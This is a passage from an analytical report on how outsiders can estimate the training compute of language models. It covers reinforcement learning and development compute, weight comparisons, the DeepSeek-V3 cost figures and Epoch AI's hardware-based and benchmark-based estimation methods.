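Reports from 2026 show a much wider range. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 4,000 A100 hours for post-training and 235,000 for pretraining. Post-training therefore took 1.7 per cent as many hours as pretraining, but the report's FLOP figures put it at 0.7 per cent of pretraining compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for the released reinforcement learning run, compared with about 35,000 for continued pretraining and 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning on example answers. These figures exclude discarded runs and experiments.

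| Model | Year | Work counted | Chip-hours | Share of pretraining chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | All post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero and data creation | 2025 | Post-training | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | Reinforcement learning | About 260,000 | About 16% of continued pretraining (estimated) |
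| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Post-training | Not stated | Over 10% (of "cost") |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | All post-training | 4,000 | 1.7% |
| Indic reasoning model | 2026 | Released reinforcement learning run | 763 | 2% of continued pretraining |
| Beam | 2026 | Reinforcement learning | About 7.1 million | About 220% |

Beam's share is about 40 times R1's, so an outsider can't safely allow for reinforcement learning by adding a fixed percentage to pretraining compute. Even when the chip-hours are known, the compute estimate depends heavily on utilisation. If Beam's reinforcement learning used the same type of chip as its pretraining, it added 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 per cent utilisation, or a third of the pretraining compute, and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 10 per cent. Above about 12 per cent, the two stages together would exceed the EU threshold.

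Developers may not know the utilisation precisely either. *Thomson* reports estimates for its larger model that use utilisation measured while training the smaller one.

### Can a reinforcement learning curve be inverted?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to study how a model's performance depends on reinforcement learning compute. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. They then fitted the curve

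R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R is the pass rate after compute C, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped, with fast gains in the middle and very small ones near the ceiling.

The S-shaped curve predicted the paper's own runs well. In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the measured results when extended to 100,000. When fitted to the same data, a power law (the type of formula used for pretraining loss) predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, while the S-shaped curve put the ceiling at 0.645.

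Solving the curve for compute gives

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

This method fails near the ceiling, as the Chinchilla formula does for heavily trained models, because the estimate depends on a tiny difference. Suppose the model in the largest run started with a pass rate of 0.25. The fitted curve then puts its pass rate at 0.636 after 100,000 chip-hours, only 0.019 higher than at 50,000. If an analyst measures the pass rate 0.01 too low, the formula gives about 63,000 chip-hours instead of 100,000. If the measurement is 0.01 too high, it exceeds the ceiling and the formula has no solution. Around 11,000 chip-hours, where the curve is steepest in proportion to compute, the same error changes the estimate by only about 6 per cent.

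The ceiling, A, is also uncertain. Khatri and colleagues repeated one training run three times and took 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error for A. In the example, raising A by 0.02 halves the estimate to about 50,000 hours.

An outsider also needs the constants for the developer's training recipe. The table below shows how many chip-hours the same 8-billion-parameter model would need, according to the fitted curves, to reach a pass rate of 0.60, again starting from 0.25.

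| Recipe | C_mid | B | A | Chip-hours to reach 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with batches of 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 16,000 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 33,000 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 36,000 |
| 8 answers per question instead of 16 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 | Never |

Other choices matter at least as much. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The curve has no term for model size, and Khatri and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

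Someone analyzing a released model would usually lack R₀, the held-out problems and the intermediate results needed to fit the curve's constants. A developer could use the curve to calculate the compute used in its own unfinished run, but it would already know that figure.

### Comparing the base and finished weights

Some developers release both the base model and the finished one, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for published models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a parameter as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001.

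| Model | Training method | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on new answers | 86.0% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Reinforcement learning on new answers | 77.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning on new answers | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Preference training on a fixed set of answers | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Preference training on a fixed set of answers | 95.2% |
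| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most parameters unchanged in every model they tested, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. The changes after reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the weight matrices. In two experiments, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, and got almost the same model.

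The share of changed parameters is a poor guide to compute, even among the models in the table. R1-Zero went through more than 20 times as many updates as the PRIME model, yet a smaller share of its parameters changed. A larger share of parameters changed in Tülu 3 8B than in R1-Zero, although Tülu's preference tuning generated no new answers during training.

Part of the effect comes from how the researchers counted, because a parameter of 0.0001 can change by 10 per cent and still count as unchanged under the fixed tolerance. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses a test suited to weights stored in bfloat16, found 36 to 92 per cent of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more parameters unchanged, but its range is much wider.

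Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning leaves so many parameters unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training data, since a model needs little adjustment to learn from answers close to those it already gives. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91 per cent of parameters unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 per cent unchanged.

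Miahi and Belilovsky instead emphasise rounding and the learning rate. A bfloat16 number changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. The Adam algorithm typically moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of 3 × 10^-6, one step is too small to change most parameters larger than about 0.0008. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99 per cent of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one step to the next. Small updates can still add up, because the training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite an experiment in which the effect disappeared when training used only 32-bit numbers.

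That experiment is strong evidence that rounding is necessary for so many parameters to appear unchanged. It doesn't rule out a role for the data, which may affect whether successive updates add up or cancel out. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarises an account in which rounding, small training steps and the structure of the pretrained weights together cause the effect.

### Why the size of the change doesn't measure the compute

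A parameter that doesn't change still adds to the training compute. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, so training included the full forward and backward calculations for them before rounding hid the result. Training therefore takes the same 6N FLOP per token whether 10 per cent of the parameters change or all of them do.

An update can also use more compute without moving the weights any further. Adam divides its steps by the usual size of the gradient, so an update based on 2,048 answers moves the weights about as far as one based on 768, although it takes 2.7 times the compute if the answers are equally long. Generating answers and then discarding them also uses compute but doesn't move the weights.

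The learning rate can affect how far the weights move more than the length of training does. Khatri and colleagues report 7,400 updates for their largest run and a standard learning rate of 5 × 10^-7. If every update had moved a parameter by the learning rate in the same direction, the parameter would have moved about 0.004. For R1-Zero, with 10,400 updates at 3 × 10^-6, it would have moved 0.031, about eight times as far. Both runs took about 100,000 chip-hours, and Khatri and colleagues used newer, faster chips.

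Within one run, the share of parameters left unchanged gives some indication of how long training lasted. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that this share fell gradually as reinforcement learning continued. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same in the PRIME run, but the share levelled off at around 80 per cent, after which it would be of little use for measuring further training. An outsider with only the weights from before and after training couldn't tell a short run at a high learning rate from a long one at a low rate.

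Many finished models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which changes most parameters. The difference between the finished and base weights therefore includes the effects of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Separating them requires the weights from between the two stages, which the developer may not have released.

Some reinforcement learning is done on models other than the finished one, so it affects the finished model's weights only indirectly. DeepSeek trained specialist models for mathematics, programming and other areas, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then used their answers as training data for DeepSeek-V3.2, which afterwards had its own reinforcement learning. The difference between the weights of V3.2 and its base model therefore includes what V3.2 learned from the specialists' answers, but not the weight updates that produced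 the specialists.

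## Can failed runs and experiments be inferred at all?

Reinforcement learning and distillation at least change the released weights, though the size of the change is a poor guide to the compute used. A failed run or discarded experiment affects the model only through what the developer learned from it, such as a better learning rate or mix of training text.

Suppose one developer trains 500 small models to find a good learning rate, and another reads the same rate in a published paper. If both then run the same training program on the same data, with the same random starting values and on chips that repeat their arithmetic exactly, they get identical weights. Any method that works only from the weights must give both developers the same estimate, although one of them did 500 more runs. More precise measurements could improve an estimate of the token count, but they can't show which developer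 did the extra runs.

The weights can still make earlier experiments seem more or less likely. An unusual architecture, for example, suggests that somebody tested it first. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek took several months to develop its memory-saving form of attention. But another developer could copy the design without doing that work, and the released weights would contain the same kinds of tensors.

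### Reused snapshots and restarted runs

An abandoned run can leave a trace if the developer trains one of its snapshots further. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) shows that released weights can retain traces of the random numbers they started from. A program generates these numbers from a seed, and their layout depends on the chip. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduce these traces, and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. K3.1-Pro may therefore be a snapshot of K3 with more post-training.

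A shared seed doesn't prove shared training, though. A developer who abandons a run after a month may start again with the same seed. The new weights then have the same starting values but contain nothing learned in the abandoned run.

Steps lost in a crash leave nothing in the weights either. A developer who restarts from a snapshot may skip some data or lower the learning rate, and those changes affect the weights but don't show how many steps were lost.

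Merging can preserve a run that would otherwise have left no trace. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes how Ai2 fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice, at different learning rates, and merged the results. Each run took about 9,000 chip-hours. Both count towards the final model, but the worse run would have been a discarded experiment if Ai2 had kept only the better one.

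In each of these cases, the compute that left a trace helped produce the released weights, so it belongs in the final-run total. The traces give no information about runs that the developer threw away entirely.

### DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million chip-hours

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of readers mistaking the cost of a final run for the whole cost of a model. DeepSeek published these figures with the model in December 2024:

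| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips.

The token count and pretraining hours are consistent with each other. For 37 billion active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and utilisation was about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

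This check can't rule out very different token counts. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the same hours would fit 8.5 to 26 trillion tokens. The hours and the token count aren't independent either. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2,664,000 hours. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from the token count, in which case the total could omit time lost to interruptions. DeepSeek does report that it never had to roll the run back.

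DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and ablations, experiments that change one part of a design to measure its effect. Its report describes some ablations in enough detail to estimate their compute. To test two of V3's features, DeepSeek trained four models with 2.4 billion active parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens each, and four models with 20.9 billion active parameters on either 540 or 578 billion tokens each. These eight runs took 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 11 per cent of V3's pretraining compute.

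DeepSeek also compared 8-bit and 16-bit training at two similar sizes, over about 1 trillion tokens. If the comparison took four more runs, the total rises to about 19 per cent. The true share is probably higher, since developers seldom publish failed experiments.

### How the $5.6 million figure was read

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, many readers took the figure to be the cost of the company's whole effort. TechSpot says it sent the stock market into a tailspin. Some coverage also attached it to the wrong model. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, for example, gives $6 million and 2,048 chips as DeepSeek's claim about R1, which DeepSeek built from V3.

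Patel and colleagues rejected this reading on 31 January 2025. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put its total server cost at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million for operation. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving models.

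Both sets of figures could be right. V3's pretraining would have occupied 4 per cent of a 50,000-chip fleet for less than two months. But the size of the fleet doesn't show how much research went into V3, because the chips had many other uses.

Later evidence weakened one of the critics' arguments. Patel and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek had left compute out of its R1 paper because the figure would reveal a larger fleet. DeepSeek later disclosed 147,000 chip-hours for R1, which 2,048 chips could complete in three days, though this total excludes some preparatory experiments.

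The size of the fleet is still uncertain. In July 2026, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cited meeting minutes that put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with 50,000 chips in early 2025, unless the new figure excludes High-Flyer's share or gives weaker chips less weight. The reliability of the minutes is also unclear. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes comments that spread that month only as "widely attributed" to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

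The analysis by Unemployment Labs supports part of DeepSeek's account, because V3's weights match Hopper chips, though the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. Its estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips is close to the disclosed 2,048, but relies on the disclosed token count and an assumed utilisation of 35 per cent. None of this evidence shows how much compute DeepSeek spent on experiments for V3.

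### How large is development compute?

Ai2 has published measurements of its development work. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that 813 development runs for its earlier OLMo models used 459 MWh of electricity, compared with 913 MWh for training the final models. For Olmo 3, development took 4.6 times as many chip-hours as the final runs.

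| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (chip-hours) | Development (chip-hours) | Development divided by final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training, long contexts and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 13 |
| Preference training | 1,900 | 65,000 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 11 |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 4.6 |

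Pretraining has the lowest ratio because its final runs are so large. The later stages take much less compute per run, so Ai2 could try many versions. The table leaves out about 4.9 million hours that Ai2 spent generating synthetic data on a different type of chip.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* presents this as a rise in development's share of total compute from about 50 to 82 per cent. But the 2025 study put development energy at half of *training* energy, or a third of the total, so the actual rise was larger. The ratio of development to training energy also depends on what counts as a final run. The 2025 study counts 84 MWh used for unreleased models as training, and moving that energy to development would raise the ratio from 0.50 to 0.66.

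For commercial developers, the evidence comes from spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. The underlying reports gave $1 billion for research, with the cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years. Assuming three would raise the total to $6 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs for models released around that time, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost roughly $500 million.

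*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public.

| Developer | What the share measures | Final runs' share | Development divided by final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, earlier OLMo models | Energy | 67% | 0.5 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 18% | 4.6 |
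| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| OpenAI | Spending | 9.6% | 9.4 |

The company figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the estimate falls to about 12 per cent.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If final runs took 10 per cent of spending at 35 per cent utilisation and everything else ran at 15 per cent, the final runs would account for 21 per cent of the FLOP. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* concludes instead that counting FLOP would make development's share even larger, which appears to be a mistake.

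The ratios range from 0.5 to 9.4, so an outsider has no standard multiplier to apply to a final run. Adding 0.5 to 9.4 times V3's $5.6 million to that figure gives a total of $8 million to $58 million, though a company-wide ratio may not suit a single model. Even the highest total is far below the $1.6 billion estimated for DeepSeek's servers.

### When the missing compute matters

Development compute matters to anyone estimating the cost of catching up with a leading developer. A follower who already knows which methods work can skip many experiments, so $5.6 million may be a fair estimate of its rental cost for repeating V3's training. That figure is too low for a developer who has to discover the methods. Because followers can skip experiments, Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction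 and Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

It also matters for export controls, which limit the chips a company can use for all its work. At Olmo 3's ratio, V3 would have taken about 15.6 million chip-hours in total, or more than ten months instead of two on 2,048 chips. Unemployment Labs' estimates of the Blackwell chips behind recent Chinese models cover only the final runs, so they leave out any extra chips the companies needed for experiments.

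Energy use is a similar case. Ai2's final runs for Olmo 3 caused an estimated 647 tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions. The whole project caused about 4,251 tonnes, including those from generating synthetic data and manufacturing the chips.

Final-run compute is usually the better measure for comparing two finished models, and the EU's guidelines also exclude failed experiments from their count. However, researchers comparing two training methods need to know whether one received much more tuning, since that could explain its better result.

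Including experiments in the total can change which of two models used more compute. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are counted. OpenAI's annual spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

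## How do outside analysts estimate compute when the developer does not state it?

Analysts who estimate a single model's compute usually count only the training run itself and leave out discarded experiments. Epoch AI keeps a large public database of such estimates. If the developer reports a compute figure, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and token count, as in 6ND. When it can't do that, it estimates compute from the chips used and the training time. For models whose developers disclose very little, it uses benchmark scores.

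The hardware method often needs more than one assumption. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming 30 per cent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP per second. *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of Epoch AI's table from March 2025, lists Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based partly on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, such a cluster would need about 136 days to do that much work.

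Analysts can use training cost to estimate chip-hours, and from those, compute. In a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, last revised around mid-2025, Epoch AI divided Mistral Large's known training cost by a cloud company's rental price to estimate its compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI could only estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

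Some estimates rest on other estimates. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI took 40 per cent of its own estimate and got 8.4 × 10^24. It then raised the entry to 1.0 × 10^25 because the older and weaker Inflection-2 reportedly used that much, and this adjustment put Inflection-2.5 on the list.

### How wide the error bands are

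Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence labels, and each label stands for a 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Label | True value lies within a factor of | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the details, or the analyst has to assume only a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent |
| Likely | 10 | Something else is ambiguous, such as the number format |
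| Speculative | 31 | Credible ranges replace most of the inputs, such as training time and hardware |

Epoch AI's example of a Likely estimate is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not state the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. The example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, because its hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. The labels involve some judgement, however. In the list of models above 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 is labelled "low-precision", a step better than "speculative".

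Even the best label, Confident, is imprecise for checking a model against a legal threshold, since a Confident estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true value of 1.5 × 10^25. The label also reflects the least certain of the compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with well-documented compute can still have a poor label.

Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of the largest models, only 9 have high-precision compute estimates, while 14 have low-precision estimates and 10 are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included OpenAI's o3, for example, because it is probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough chips. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out being above it.

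Errors in individual estimates matter less when the aim is a total, since overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the emissions from training 5,227 popular Hugging Face models. It sorts the models into three tiers by how much the developers disclosed, and fills gaps in the second tier with patterns from the first. The total is 60,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, give or take 24,000, which is a tighter margin than Epoch AI's best label gives for one model. The errors wouldn't cancel if developers who disclose little also train differently.

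### Llama 3.1 405B, where the methods agree

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B that analysts can try every method on it. Its paper gives 15.6 trillion training tokens, utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours. The benchmark estimates come from tests in which Epoch AI hid the true figure.

| Method | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B (FLOP) |
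|---|---|
| Meta's stated figure | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, at Meta's utilisation | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, assuming 30 to 50 per cent | 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark scores, hiding this model's compute | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark scores, hiding the whole Llama 3 family's | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The exact match between the first two rows is weak evidence, because Meta probably used 6ND or something close to it. The chip-hours are better evidence, and they give a result 10 to 25 per cent above 6ND. A gap in that direction is unsurprising, because attention adds about 6 per cent to the operations 6ND counts, and the hours may include crashes or post-training, when the chips did less useful work than the utilisation figure implies. Dividing 6ND by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed in those hours gives an overall utilisation of about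 35 per cent.

An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed the usual range of utilisation would have produced a range that contains the correct figure. Every estimate in the table is also above the EU's 10^25 threshold, so each method would have given this model the same classification.

### gpt-oss-120b, where chip-hours have to stand in for tokens

For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million H100-hours and "trillions of tokens". Its account of pretraining includes neither the utilisation nor the number format. An analyst can set the two formulas for compute equal to each other and solve for the tokens:

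D = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation / 6N

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit, so 2.1 million GPU-hours could deliver at most 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 5.13 billion active parameters takes about 31 billion FLOP per token. At full utilisation, the run would have processed 243 trillion tokens, so each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 2.4 trillion tokens.

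| Utilisation | Compute, 16-bit (FLOP) | Tokens, 16-bit | Tokens, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 × 10^23 | 24 trillion | 49 trillion |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 49 trillion | 97 trillion |
| 30% | 2.2 × 10^24 | 73 trillion | 146 trillion |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10^24 | 97 trillion | 194 trillion |
| 50% | 3.7 × 10^24 | 121 trillion | 243 trillion |

The highest token count is ten times the lowest. On a log scale, half of that range comes from the number format and the lower end of the utilisation range, neither of which an outsider can check. The released weights don't show the original format because OpenAI converted most of them to about 4 bits during post-training.

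It is also unclear whether the hours include reinforcement learning. They appear in the card's section on pretraining, which suggests that they don't. But the card describes them as what the "training run" required, and OpenAI's announcement mentions a "high-compute RL stage" after pretraining. If a third of the hours went to that stage, every token count in the table falls by a third.

Assuming the usual 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, gpt-oss-120b would have processed 97 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the 38 trillion that Liquid AI disclosed for its mixture-of-experts model. That is possible, particularly since D counts repeats, so 97 trillion could be five passes over about 19 trillion unique tokens. It is at least as plausible that utilisation was below 40 per cent. Beam, another mixture-of-experts model, got only about 14 per cent of its chips' peak once lost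 time is included. At that rate gpt-oss-120b would have processed 34 trillion tokens, and at DeepSeek-V3's 35 per cent it would have processed 85 trillion.

According to the card, the smaller model in the release, gpt-oss-20b, needed "almost 10x fewer" hours than the larger one. It has 3.61 billion active parameters, so on the same number of tokens and at the same utilisation it should have needed only about 1.4 times fewer. Either OpenAI trained the larger model on roughly seven times as many tokens, or the larger model ran much less efficiently, or the two sets of hours cover different work. If gpt-oss-20b ran at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it processed about 14 trillion tokens, an ordinary number for 2025. If the larger model processed the same number, its utilisation was under 6 per cent, which is very low for pretraining. The larger model may well have had both more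 tokens and lower utilisation.

The uncertainty about tokens affects the compute estimate less. Even at full 16-bit speed, the hardware could not have performed 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in the reported hours. It would have needed 8-bit arithmetic at 67 per cent utilisation, which is well above the usual range. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that the work done in those hours was below the threshold, but has little idea whether the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens or 150 trillion.

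### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Without tokens or chip-hours, an analyst can still ask how much compute other models needed to do equally well on tests. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. Leaving aside points gained by guessing, such a curve has the form

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where S is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50 per cent, and k sets the steepness. Solving for the compute gives

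x = m + ln(S / (1 − S)) / k

Each benchmark gives its own answer, and in the list of large models Epoch AI used the median.

The method works badly near the top of the curve. On a benchmark with k = 1.5, for example, ten times more compute raises the score from 18 to 50 per cent, and another ten times raises it to 82. An error of 3 percentage points in the score changes the compute estimate by about 20 per cent for a model that scores 50 per cent, but by a factor of two to four for one that scores 95 per cent. Analysts therefore need new, harder benchmarks for the strongest models, but fewer models with known compute have scores on them.

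Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute figures it already had, by hiding those figures. These tests are the closest thing to checking an outside estimate against a later disclosure.

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
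| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B, family hidden | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B, family hidden | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B, family hidden | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2 (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.0), which is respectable for a method that needs nothing from the developer. But the estimates for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B are above 10^25 FLOP, when the true figures are below it. The test is also somewhat easier than the real task of estimating compute for undisclosed models, because all the models tested come from developers who publish their figures.

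#### Circular estimates

An estimate made this way can't be used to study how compute affects performance, because it already relies on an assumption about that relationship. Epoch AI labels such entries in its database and tells users to exclude them from that kind of analysis.

Because of the same circularity, compute estimates from benchmarks can't be used to compare training methods. They are based on the assumption that every model was trained with roughly average efficiency. If a developer finds a recipe that gets the same scores from a quarter of the compute, the curve gives an estimate that is four times too high. The large overestimate for DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek designed to be cheap to train, may be an example.

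#### Old curves and new models

Benchmark curves go out of date, as scaling-law constants do, and curves fitted to older models overstate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI reduced this bias by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from benchmark scores because the model came out later than the others, so its true compute was probably lower than the curves implied.

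Patel and Han's results for small models suggest how fast the bias might grow. If the gains they measured from better data and better methods multiply, the compute needed fell about 1.9-fold a year, so curves would overstate a model's compute by a factor of 3.5 after two years. That overstatement is larger than the average error in Epoch AI's tests, and taking the median over more benchmarks wouldn't remove it because it pushes every estimate upward.

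The cost of using models has fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

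These are prices for running a model, so correcting a training estimate by a factor of 13 for each year that has passed would be a mistake. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. A developer can even lower the running cost by training a smaller model for longer, which raises the training compute. The price data does show how quickly a fixed score stops being a sign of a large model.

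The speed of improvement also varies by subject. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 a year on games. If training efficiency improves as unevenly, the estimate for a recent model will depend on which benchmarks the analyst includes.

Reasoning models are even harder to estimate because their scores depend on reinforcement learning and the long text they generate before replying, as well as on pretraining. Epoch AI did not apply its curves to them, which by late 2026 excludes many of the models analysts would most like to estimate.

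### What recent open-weight releases disclose

Training compute used to be easy to estimate for large Chinese open-weight models because their developers published parameter and token counts. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-parameter model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, so the 6ND estimate of its pretraining compute is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

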